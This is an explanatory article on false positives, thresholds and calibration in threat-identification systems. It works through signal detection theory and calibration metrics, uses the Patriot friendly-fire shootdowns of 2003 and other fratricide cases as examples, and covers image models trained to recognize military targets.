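# False positives and calibration when general AI models are specialized to identify threats

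## How threat identification is measured: thresholds, base rates and calibration

Threat identification means deciding whether an aircraft, a building, a stretch of network traffic or a person is hostile. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and security firms have long given this work to radar operators, image analysts and purpose-built software. Some now take a general AI model, trained on broad collections of text and images, and train it further on military or security data to flag threats.

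A system that identifies threats can miss a real threat or flag a harmless case, which is a false positive. The number of false positives depends on discrimination (how well the system separates threats from harmless cases), the threshold (how much evidence is required to flag a case) and the base rate (the share of real threats among the cases it examines). A calibrated system is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Extra training can change discrimination, threshold or calibration without changing the others, so each needs its own measure.

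### From a general model to a threat identifier

A general model gets its abilities from pretraining, in which a program adjusts the model's weights until it predicts pieces of text or images well across an enormous number of examples on many subjects. Specialization continues this training on narrower material. People often call all of this further training fine-tuning, but it takes several forms, which developers commonly use one after another.

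Continued pretraining trains the model on the same prediction task with new data, such as field manuals, incident reports or satellite imagery. The model learns vocabulary and facts from this data without labels. Supervised fine-tuning uses labelled pairs, such as a radar track with the answer "hostile" or an email with the answer "harmless", and raises the probability the model assigns to the labelled answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

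These methods can move the threshold without anyone intending it. If half the examples in a labelled set are hostile, the model is trained as if half of all cases were hostile. A reward for each threat found, with no penalty for false positives, encourages the model to flag cases on weak evidence. In both cases the model will find more threats in a test, even if it has not become any better at telling a threat from a harmless case.

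### Combat identification and the price of each mistake

Combat identification is the task of deciding whether an object or person on a battlefield is friendly, neutral or hostile. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, describes it as combining a general picture of where friendly and enemy units are with specific evidence about the vehicle or aircraft in view. Congress wanted the study because of fratricide, the killing or wounding of one's own or allied forces by mistake, which accounted for 24% of US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War.

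Identification usually takes several judgements in a row. An observer who sees a blob in a thermal sight has to judge whether it is a tank or a large warm rock, whether a vehicle has wheels or tracks, whether a tank is of foreign make, and whether a foreign tank belongs to an ally, all before deciding whether to fire. Errors can also occur before the observer looks at anything. The study reproduces a US Army breakdown of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. In that breakdown, target misidentification accounts for 26% and failures of coordination for 45%, so a better classifier would have addressed only part of the problem.

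How an observer responds to an ambiguous object depends on the consequences of each possible mistake, so the same radar contact can justify firing in one setting and waiting in another. The study's clearest example contrasts two kinds of air defence. An aircraft carrier is a single, extremely valuable asset that one attacker can disable, so the US Navy's wartime rule was to treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least no threat. Fighter pilots defending a wide area had further layers of defence behind them to meet any intruder that got past, so they assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until positive evidence showed otherwise.

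In a schematic curve, the Office of Technology Assessment shows total losses falling as measures against fratricide tighten, then rising again because soldiers who hesitate too long die from enemy fire. People also change how much evidence they require without noticing. In training exercises, air-defence gunners who had just come under mock attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, although nobody had taught them to. The attack gave them little information about that aircraft, but they now needed less evidence to call it hostile.

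### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory gives these choices a mathematical form. It grew out of work in the early 1950s on signals in noisy communication channels, and psychologists soon adopted it to study human perception. David Green and John Swets set it out in a 1966 textbook that is still the standard reference. Hanover College's teaching page *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with a British radar operator in the Second World War who sees faint dots on a screen and must decide whether to call out the fighters, a decision with four possible outcomes.

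| | Operator reports a raid | Operator reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy aircraft are there | Hit: fighters may meet the raid before it reaches land | Miss: the raid may catch British aircraft on the ground |
| No enemy aircraft are there | False positive ("false alarm" in the theory): scarce fuel wasted, crews tired before the next raid | Correct rejection: crews rest and fuel stays in the tanks |

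Two rates summarize the table. The hit rate is the share of real threats that the operator reports, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the operator reports. The miss rate is 100% minus the hit rate, and the correct rejection rate is 100% minus the false positive rate, so neither adds information.

When readings from healthy and diseased cases overlap, no cut-off can eliminate both missed cases and false alarms. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In its hypothetical figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will catch most cases but also alarm some healthy patients.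 Lowering the cut-off to 20 catches more cases and alarms more healthy patients, while raising it does the reverse.

The same holds for people whom a government might search or put on a no-fly list. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, applies the theory to homeland security and notes that the predictive scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap however accurate the algorithm is. Somebody has to choose a threshold before the score can be used to make a decision.

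The standard measure of discrimination is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. If the evidence from threats and from harmless cases follows bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between the two peaks. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the system cannot tell threats from harmless cases.

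An example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows what d′ adds to the percentage of correct answers. Two people study a set of faces and later try to pick them out from an equal number of new ones. The first recognizes 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones, for 84% correct overall. The second recognizes 98% of the old faces but wrongly accepts half of the new ones, for 74% correct. Their d′ is about 2.0 in both cases, which means they distinguish old faces from new ones about equally well, but the second person is readier to say "old". A threat-detection model could change in the same way if further training meant that it labels more cases "hostile". A developer who reported only the hit rate would then show an improvement from 84% to 98%, although the model was hardly any better at distinguishing hostile cases from harmless ones.

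A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves a system along its curve, and only a change in discrimination moves it to another curve. Swets and colleagues give a mammography example in which a strict threshold finds 80% of cancers with a 20% false positive rate, and a lenient one finds 95% with a 50% false positive rate. Discrimination, measured by d′, is nearly the same at both thresholds (1.68 and 1.64), so they lie on practically the same curve.

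The same article describes a study in which discrimination itself improved. Six general radiologists read 118 mammograms unaided, and months later read them again with a checklist of features and a statistical estimate of the probability of cancer. The area under their ROC curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false positive rate of 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept the old hit rate and cut the false positive rate from 20% to 8%.

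The area under the curve is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen real threat a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It does not depend on the assumption of two equal bell curves, so the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as often the more robust choice in applied work. The simple formula for d′ also fails when a system finds every threat or makes no false positives, since z has no value at 0% or 100%. This happens often in tests with only a few real threats. The usual correction for a perfect hit rate is to subtract half a case, so a system that finds 25 threats out of 25 gets a hit rate of 98%, though that figure is only a sensible guess.

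All of these figures depend on knowing the correct answer for each test case. Medicine can confirm answers through surgery and autopsy, but Swets and colleagues warn that the confirmed cases tend to be advanced and therefore easy, and that a method's measured accuracy is inflated if its own output helped determine the correct answer. Military and intelligence data seem at least as exposed to both problems, and an analyst's label for a site goes unchecked if nobody ever visits it.

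### Ten hostile objects in ten thousand

Suppose a system examines 10,000 objects, of which 10 are hostile, with a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. This system is very good by the standards of the examples above. Its d′ is about 2.93, because z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64. The area under its ROC curve is 0.98 under the bell-curve assumption.

The system flags 9 of the 10 hostile objects and 5% of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is about 500. An operator therefore receives about 509 flags, 9 of which are real threats. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real threats, is less than 2%.

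Before the system looks at an object, the odds that the object is hostile are 1 to 999. The system flags 90% of hostile objects and 5% of harmless ones, so a flag is 18 times as likely for a hostile object and multiplies the odds by 18. Although a flag is strong evidence, it raises the odds only to 18 to 999, or about 1 to 55.

Overall accuracy hides all this. The system classifies 95% of the objects correctly, while a system that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

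The make-up of the test set matters just as much. If half the objects in it are hostile, the same system, with the same hit rate and false positive rate, has a precision of about 95%. When a developer publishes precision from a balanced test set, readers can infer almost nothing about precision in the field unless they also know the base rate there. To reach even 50% precision when 1 object in 1,000 is hostile, with the hit rate still at 90%, the false positive rate would have to drop from 5% to 0.09%, which requires a d′ of about 4.4.

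### Where the threshold should be

A stricter threshold would remove many of the 500 false positives but also lose some of the 9 hits. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a false positive is compared with a missed threat. W. Wesley Peterson, Theodore Birdsall and William Fox derived an exact rule for this decision in 1954. *Signal Detection Theory*, a review chapter by the New York University psychologist Landy, explains the reasoning step by step.

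Take one object and the evidence about it. Flagging it, as opposed to letting it pass, gains something if the object is a threat: the benefit of a hit, plus the cost of the miss that did not happen. If the object is harmless, flagging it loses the benefit of a correct rejection and incurs the cost of a false positive. Weight each of these sums by the probability, given the evidence, that the object is a threat or harmless. Flagging is the better choice when the weighted gain exceeds the weighted loss. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, then separates what the evidence contributes from what the base rate contributes. The result is a threshold S:

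S = (share of harmless cases ÷ share of threats) × (benefit of a correct rejection + cost of a false positive) ÷ (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss)

S is the minimum likelihood ratio at which a flag is worthwhile. The evidence must be at least S times as likely if the object is a threat as it is if the object is harmless. S is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. The first factor on the right is the odds against a threat, calculated from the base rate, and it grows as threats become rarer. The second is the ratio of the stakes when the object is harmless to the stakes when it is a threat.

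Swets and colleagues give two examples. If threats and harmless cases are equally common and being right about a threat matters twice as much as being right about a harmless case, the threshold S is 1/2, which is lenient. If a third of the cases are threats and being right matters equally for both kinds, S is 2. They say the thresholds observed in practice range from about 5 (strict) to about 1/5 (lenient).

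The 10-in-10,000 system needs an S far outside that range, 999 if the stakes are equal. The following table uses the bell-curve model, with d′ fixed at 2.93, to show how the system would perform at the best threshold for each of three judgements about the stakes.

| Stakes on a threat, relative to a harmless case | Best S | Hit rate | False positive rate | Threats found (of 10) | False positives | Precision |
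|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 999 | 18% | 0.007% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 74% |
| 100 times as high | 10 | 75% | 1.2% | 7.5 | 122 | 6% |
| About 590 times as high | 1.7 | 90% | 5% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The bottom row shows the original system. Its threshold is right only for someone who judges the stakes on a real threat to be nearly 600 times those on a harmless object. That may be reasonable if a flag only makes an analyst look at a photograph again, but if a flag launches a missile, the same threshold means accepting 55 strikes on harmless objects for each strike on a hostile one. The system's d′ and ROC curve are the same in both cases.

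The false positive rate of 0.007% in the top row may be unreliable, because it lies far out in the tail of the bell curve, where real data may well not follow the model. At that rate, a test with 9,990 harmless objects would be expected to produce fewer than one false positive, so verifying the rate requires a very large collection of harmless cases.

The stakes are a judgement about what matters, so they don't come from an experiment either. Swets and colleagues note that a decision maker who cannot put a value on each outcome can use the ratio alone. The Navy's rule for carriers and the area-defence rule each amount to such a ratio, set by doctrine but never written down as a number.

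Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener. Weapons are extremely rare, which is a reason to set a strict threshold, but a missed weapon can mean a hijacking, which is a reason to set a lenient one. Experiments cited by Landy suggest that people choose thresholds badly when one kind of case is much more common than the other.

### Confidence and calibration

Many systems give a probability as well as a label of "threat" or "no threat". A language model can provide one through the probability it assigns to the word "hostile" or through a percentage it writes in its answer. Either figure is useful only if it matches actual outcomes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition of calibration. About 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct, and the proportion correct should match the confidence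 at every other level.

When probabilities are calibrated, they already account for the base rate, so the threshold depends only on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a threat is R times as bad as flagging a harmless case, the system should flag any case whose probability of being a threat is above 1 ÷ (1 + R). The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and about 1% if missing a threat is 100 times as bad. The same formula can be used to work out the value of R that a chosen threshold implies. The strict and lenient mammography thresholds above correspond to cancer probabilities of 5% and 2%, so a radiologist who uses them is treating a missed cancer as 19 or 49 times as bad as flagging a healthy patient.

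Miscalibration changes the threshold in use, even when commanders have not changed their judgement about how to weigh false alarms against missed threats. Suppose they set a cut-off of 5%, and the model reports 10% for a class of objects of which only 1% are hostile. The system will flag every object in that class, although the actual rate is below the cut-off.

To measure calibration, Guo and colleagues sort predictions into groups by confidence, say 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions. A plot of the one against the other is a reliability diagram, and perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

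ECE = the sum, over all groups, of (share of predictions in the group) × (gap between accuracy and average confidence in the group)

The Brier score is older than ECE and doesn't require grouping predictions. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) to settle how to grade forecasts such as "70% chance of rain", which he said meteorologists had disputed for more than half a century. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, the score is the average of (p − x)², where p is the predicted probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is best. Unlike ECE, the Brier score responds to discrimination as well as calibration.

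The next table gives the probability of "hostile" that three imaginary systems assign to the same ten objects, two of which are hostile.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects 1 and 2 (hostile) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Objects 3 and 4 (harmless) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Objects 5 to 10 (harmless) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
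| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

System A gives every object the base rate of 0.2. It is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 20% of the objects are hostile, but it is useless for finding the hostile ones. System B rates both hostile objects above all the harmless ones, so any threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 would sort the ten without error. However, its probabilities are very poorly calibrated. It gives the eight harmless objects a 0.6 probability of being hostile, which is a gap of 0.6 for 80% of its predictions. The gap for the other 20% is 0.1, so the weighted sum is 0.50. B has a worse Brier score than A, even though A cannot discriminate at all. System C is calibrated and discriminates fairly well, and it has the best Brier score of the three even though B separates the objects better.

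In real networks too, a more accurate model can be less well calibrated. Guo and colleagues showed this with two designs that are now outdated. They compared LeNet, a small five-layer network of an older design, with a 110-layer ResNet on a standard set of photographs in 100 categories. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. ResNet classified more of the photographs correctly, but its confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

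Both scores are easy to misread when threats are rare. A system that assigned 0.1% to each of the 10,000 objects in the earlier example would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.001, but it would not distinguish the ten hostile objects from the rest. Another system might state 90% confidence for 20 of the 10,000 objects when only 5 of those 20 are hostile, and be exactly right about the rest. Its alarms would be overconfident by 65 percentage points, but its ECE would be only 0.0013 because alarms are such a small share of all predictions. Its maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group and which Guo and colleagues recommend for high-risk uses, would be 0.65. For a threat detector, the calibration of flagged cases should be reported separately.

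Miscalibration is also easier to repair afterwards than poor discrimination. In the table, converting every 0.9 from System B to 1 and every 0.6 to 0 would make its probabilities perfect. No such conversion could help System A, because it gives hostile and harmless objects the same number. The correction methods that Guo and colleagues test are conversions of this kind. They use labelled cases to learn how stated confidence relates to accuracy, and they leave the network itself unchanged. They assume that the labelled cases come from the same distribution as the ones the system will meet later. A model that learned its conversion in peacetime, or on a test range, would need a new one when the base rate changed.

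## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army had designed its Patriot missile system and trained the crews for heavy missile attacks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, however, nearly everything in the sky was friendly, so the base rate of threats was much lower than the Army had prepared for. Patriots intercepted Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they also shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in total. Patriot's computer followed programmed rules, so these errors did not depend on machine learning.

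### How the system classified a track

A Patriot radar tracks each object it detects. The computer classifies the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, by comparing its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions, so it would be heading for the battery itself.

Drawing on more than 35 years of work on air defence, much of it as an Army psychologist, Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that what happens next depends on the battery's operating mode. In semi-automatic mode the battery cannot fire until an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

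Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few harmless objects fly there, and a missed warhead could destroy a city, so it made sense to fire on modest evidence. Patriot works lower, amid ordinary air traffic. When the Army introduced it in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for a person to work through each engagement. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. The Army still came to trust the automatic mode, and afterwards it cut the training and experience level of Patriot crews.

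### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the official inquiry and gives the sequence of events.

At 2:48 a.m. local time, the pilot was slightly below 18,000 feet and had just begun to descend towards the base. The descent matched a Patriot battery's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

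The battery then sent a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should answer automatically, but it got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The Royal Air Force had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the two airmen did not know they needed it.

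The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, as the rules for self-defence allowed, and their missile instantly killed both airmen in the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the aircraft's flight path changed.

The crew could see little that gave them a reason to overrule the computer. The symbol was the computer's own conclusion. The missing IFF reply may have looked like separate confirmation, but it was already one of the criteria behind the symbol, so treating it as new evidence would have counted it twice. The crew could not get better evidence because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could contact battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with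 a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace they would have been more likely to recognize the track as a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognizing generic threats, and the board noted that their training had not focused on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms.

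US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, held its own investigation and found that the transponder failure led to the misidentification and that the crew were not negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among the contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the training and the planning of aircraft routes. A working transponder would have saved this Tornado, but under the same criteria and rules the next aircraft with a silent transponder would have been in the same danger.

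### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to add a human check. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk and were near Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile, and the air-defence command centre recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later a battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes CENTCOM's finding that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

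Two matching reports justify much more confidence than one only if their errors are independent. Suppose each report multiplies the odds of a real missile by 18, like the flags in the 10-in-10,000 example. Two independent reports multiply the odds by 324. If a single cause produced both reports, such as one aircraft meeting the same criteria in two copies of the same software, the combined factor stays near 18.

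Published accounts differ on what the command centre then ordered. The Post reported that it ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the centre said only "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant it as preparation. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. In this version, the commanders' second look failed because readying the launchers, which was meant to allow time for thought, caused the launch.

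CENTCOM found that the operators had mistaken the aircraft for a missile, but Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and says there was nothing at that position. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

People who worked with the batteries were familiar with false tracks. In a press account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a witness named Riggs describes screens showing incoming missiles that did not exist or were really US aircraft. A representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, once ran into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

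The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriots needed to stop. The US military had accepted a similar trade-off in 1991, when Patriots had standing orders not to fire at aircraft, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's chapter *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*. Friendly pilots strayed into Army air-defence areas many times without being shot down from the ground, but Patriot contributed essentially nothing to defence against enemy aircraft.

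### Forty-one thousand sorties and nine missiles

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or loss of life. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) gives matching figures for missiles and sorties.

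The task force described this as 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile, though the ratio is closer to 4,600 to one. The next table assumes that Patriots engage all nine missiles and shows the effect of different false positive rates over 41,000 sorties.

| False positives per friendly sortie | Expected wrongful engagements | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% |
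| 1 in 20,500 (the two actual shootdowns) | 2 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |

If a system wrongly engaged one in every 10,000 friendly flights, testers who flew 1,000 friendly sorties past it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no errors. Over the whole campaign, the same system would be expected to attack four friendly aircraft.

The bell-curve formula gives Patriot a d′ of about 5.5, nearly twice the 2.93 of the earlier example, if the hit rate is nine out of nine, with the usual correction of half a case, and the false positive rate is 2 in 41,000. An estimate from nine missiles and two errors is very rough. Despite the high d′, nearly one in five engagements was an attack on a friendly aircraft.

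Counting by sortie also treats all flights alike, though many never came near a Patriot and others passed several. The task force preferred to count the chances for each of about 60 batteries to observe a friendly aircraft, which it put in the millions. By that measure, the rate of wrongful engagement was around one in a million or lower.

The task force found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that air-defence systems shared far less information than their users assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". It criticized the largely automatic operating method, which relied on crews to trust the software. That method would be necessary in a heavy missile attack, but it suited Iraq badly. By the rule for the best threshold, firing requires very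 strong evidence when the odds against a threat are 4,600 to 1, unless a missed missile is thousands of times worse than a lost aircraft.

Its remedy was to give operators more involvement and control. Hawley supports closer oversight but doubts that it will work unless operators have much more expertise, because people are poor at watching an automatic system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. After 2003, the Army began teaching crews how to question the computer's classification, but it did not lengthen the training substantially. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

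### How the 1991 friendly-fire figure was counted

The choice of denominator matters just as much for the best-known statistic on friendly fire, that it caused 24% of US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter *Avoiding Fratricide* bases this figure on 35 deaths out of 148. It counts deaths because the definition of "wounded" is ambiguous. Army Technology reports that friendly fire wounded another 72 Americans. The percentage excludes allied victims, including nine British soldiers killed when US aircraft hit their armoured vehicles.

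Military writers had long used a figure of about 2%. The rise to 24% made the problem seem much worse, but it was partly because Iraq killed few Americans. If enemy fire had killed ten times as many, the same 35 deaths would have made up 3% of the total. Some analysts therefore prefer to compare friendly-fire deaths with enemy losses. At least 20,000 Iraqis were killed, so by that measure the figure is less than 0.2%.

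Better detection accounts for another part of the increase. Only US tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave a recognizable trace, so investigators could identify friendly hits that would have gone unnoticed in earlier wars. The old 2% figure was also too low. The Office of Technology Assessment found much higher rates in the few cases where reliable estimates exist.

*Fratricide in Air-Land Operations* (Cruz, 1996) counts 28 known fratricide incidents in the Gulf War, nine of which involved both air and land forces.

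### Why silence does not identify an enemy

IFF began in the early years of radar, when operators could detect an aircraft at night or through cloud but could not tell whose it was. Engineers partly solved this problem with the transponder, a radio that answers a query automatically. Modern military transponders encrypt the exchange so that an enemy cannot easily imitate the answer, which makes a correct reply strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly.

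An aircraft that doesn't answer an identification query may be hostile, but it may also be neutral, have a broken transponder or be using the wrong code. The battery sending the query can also be at fault. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted set of codes known as Mode 1 alongside the encrypted Mode 4, but the battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The British board counted this as a contributory factor, although a complete power failure in the Tornado would presumably have disabled both modes.

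The chance that a silent track is an enemy missile depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to answer and how greatly they outnumber missiles. If 2% of friendly flights failed to answer and enemy missiles never answered, 41,000 sorties would produce 820 silent friendly flights, compared with nine missiles. A silent track would then have only about a 1% chance of being a missile, even though any given missile would be 50 times as likely to be silent as any given friendly aircraft. For a silent track to be at least as likely to be a missile as a friendly aircraft, friendly equipment could fail on no more than about one flight in 4,600. Ten years before the invasion, the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that when the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, so the lack of a reply would probably not justify firing.

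To identify an enemy positively, an observer needs evidence that does not depend on the target's cooperation, such as its radio emissions or the shape of its radar echo. A jet engine's spinning blades change the frequency of the echo in a way that is characteristic of the engine, but this does not reveal who owns the aircraft. The civilian Boeing 757 and the military C-17 can carry the same engine, and in 1991 Iraq and France flew the same type of French-made aircraft. The US armed services agreed that no single measurement would be enough to identify an enemy.

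Where such evidence is missing, the rules of engagement determine how to treat an unknown track. The Office of Technology Assessment observes that soldiers who fear for their lives tend to treat it as hostile to protect themselves, much as the Navy does to protect a carrier. In some places, the rule depends on where the aircraft is. Commanders may reserve a strip of airspace in which missile batteries may attack anything, and forbid friendly pilots to enter it. This works only if every friendly pilot knows where the strip is and stays out of it.

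Because the Patriot crew in Kuwait received no reply from the aircraft and feared an attack, it treated an uncertain identification as a case of self-defence.

### Vincennes and the Black Hawks

Two earlier disasters involved more human error and less trust in a computer's label. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members under stress misread the information and reported a descending Iranian fighter. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of people and automation in air defence, examines the case alongside the Patriot shootdowns.

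In April 1994 two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people (Office of Special Investigations, 1997). The helicopters were using a different IFF code from the one assigned to aircraft inside the no-fly zone, so the fighters did not get the reply they needed. The pilots flew past for a closer look and mistook the Black Hawks for Soviet-made Hind helicopters, which Iraq flew. Controllers in a US radar aircraft had known about the Black Hawks but did not warn the pilots. The visual check was a separate source of evidence, unlike the Patriot crew's symbol, but it still failed. The pilots already expected an enemy and had only a brief look.

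### Gettysburg and the war with Iran

In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed its target after the two crew members had ejected. The other passed about one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's 152-page investigation.

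The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, so the fear was reasonable. But IFF had been failing for weeks, and Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new team had just taken over in the ship's combat centre and did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. Observers on the Gettysburg also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Operators labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and anyone who thought no friendly aircraft were still flying would almost certainly see an unknown object as a threat.

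The investigators blamed people as well as equipment. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that they found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody on board challenged the mistake firmly enough. The officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

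Friendly fire has continued in the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026. On the night of 1 March, US Eastern time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) recounts press reports that soon named a Kuwaiti F/A-18 as the likely attacker. If those reports are right, a pilot made or accepted the identification, and the incident is more like the Black Hawk shootdown than the Patriot ones. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* described the cause as still unclear.

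On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 went down in the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks on ships and American forces. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding that the pilot ejected because another US aircraft had targeted the F-16 by mistake. The pilot survived. CENTCOM is still investigating, and it is not yet clear whether a weapon hit the F-16.

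## Image models trained to find military objects

Engineers wrote the criteria that Patriot used to classify a track, so a board of inquiry could read them afterwards and judge them too broad. An image recognition model instead learns from labelled pictures which patterns go with a missile launcher or a tank, so it has no written criteria to review. What it learns depends on the pictures its developers had. The public evidence on how such models perform comes mainly from a US Air Force test in 2021, a small research model called SAMChat, and Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme.

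### The Air Force test of 2021

The evidence for the Air Force case comes from remarks by one officer, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior official for intelligence and surveillance. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports his remarks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed the article in its news digest that December.

Simpson described an experimental target recognition program that performed well on its first images, which came from a sensor with a slanting view of one surface-to-surface missile. The program then had to find several missiles using data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but it estimated that it was right 90% of the time. Simpson blamed the Air Force for supplying the wrong training data.

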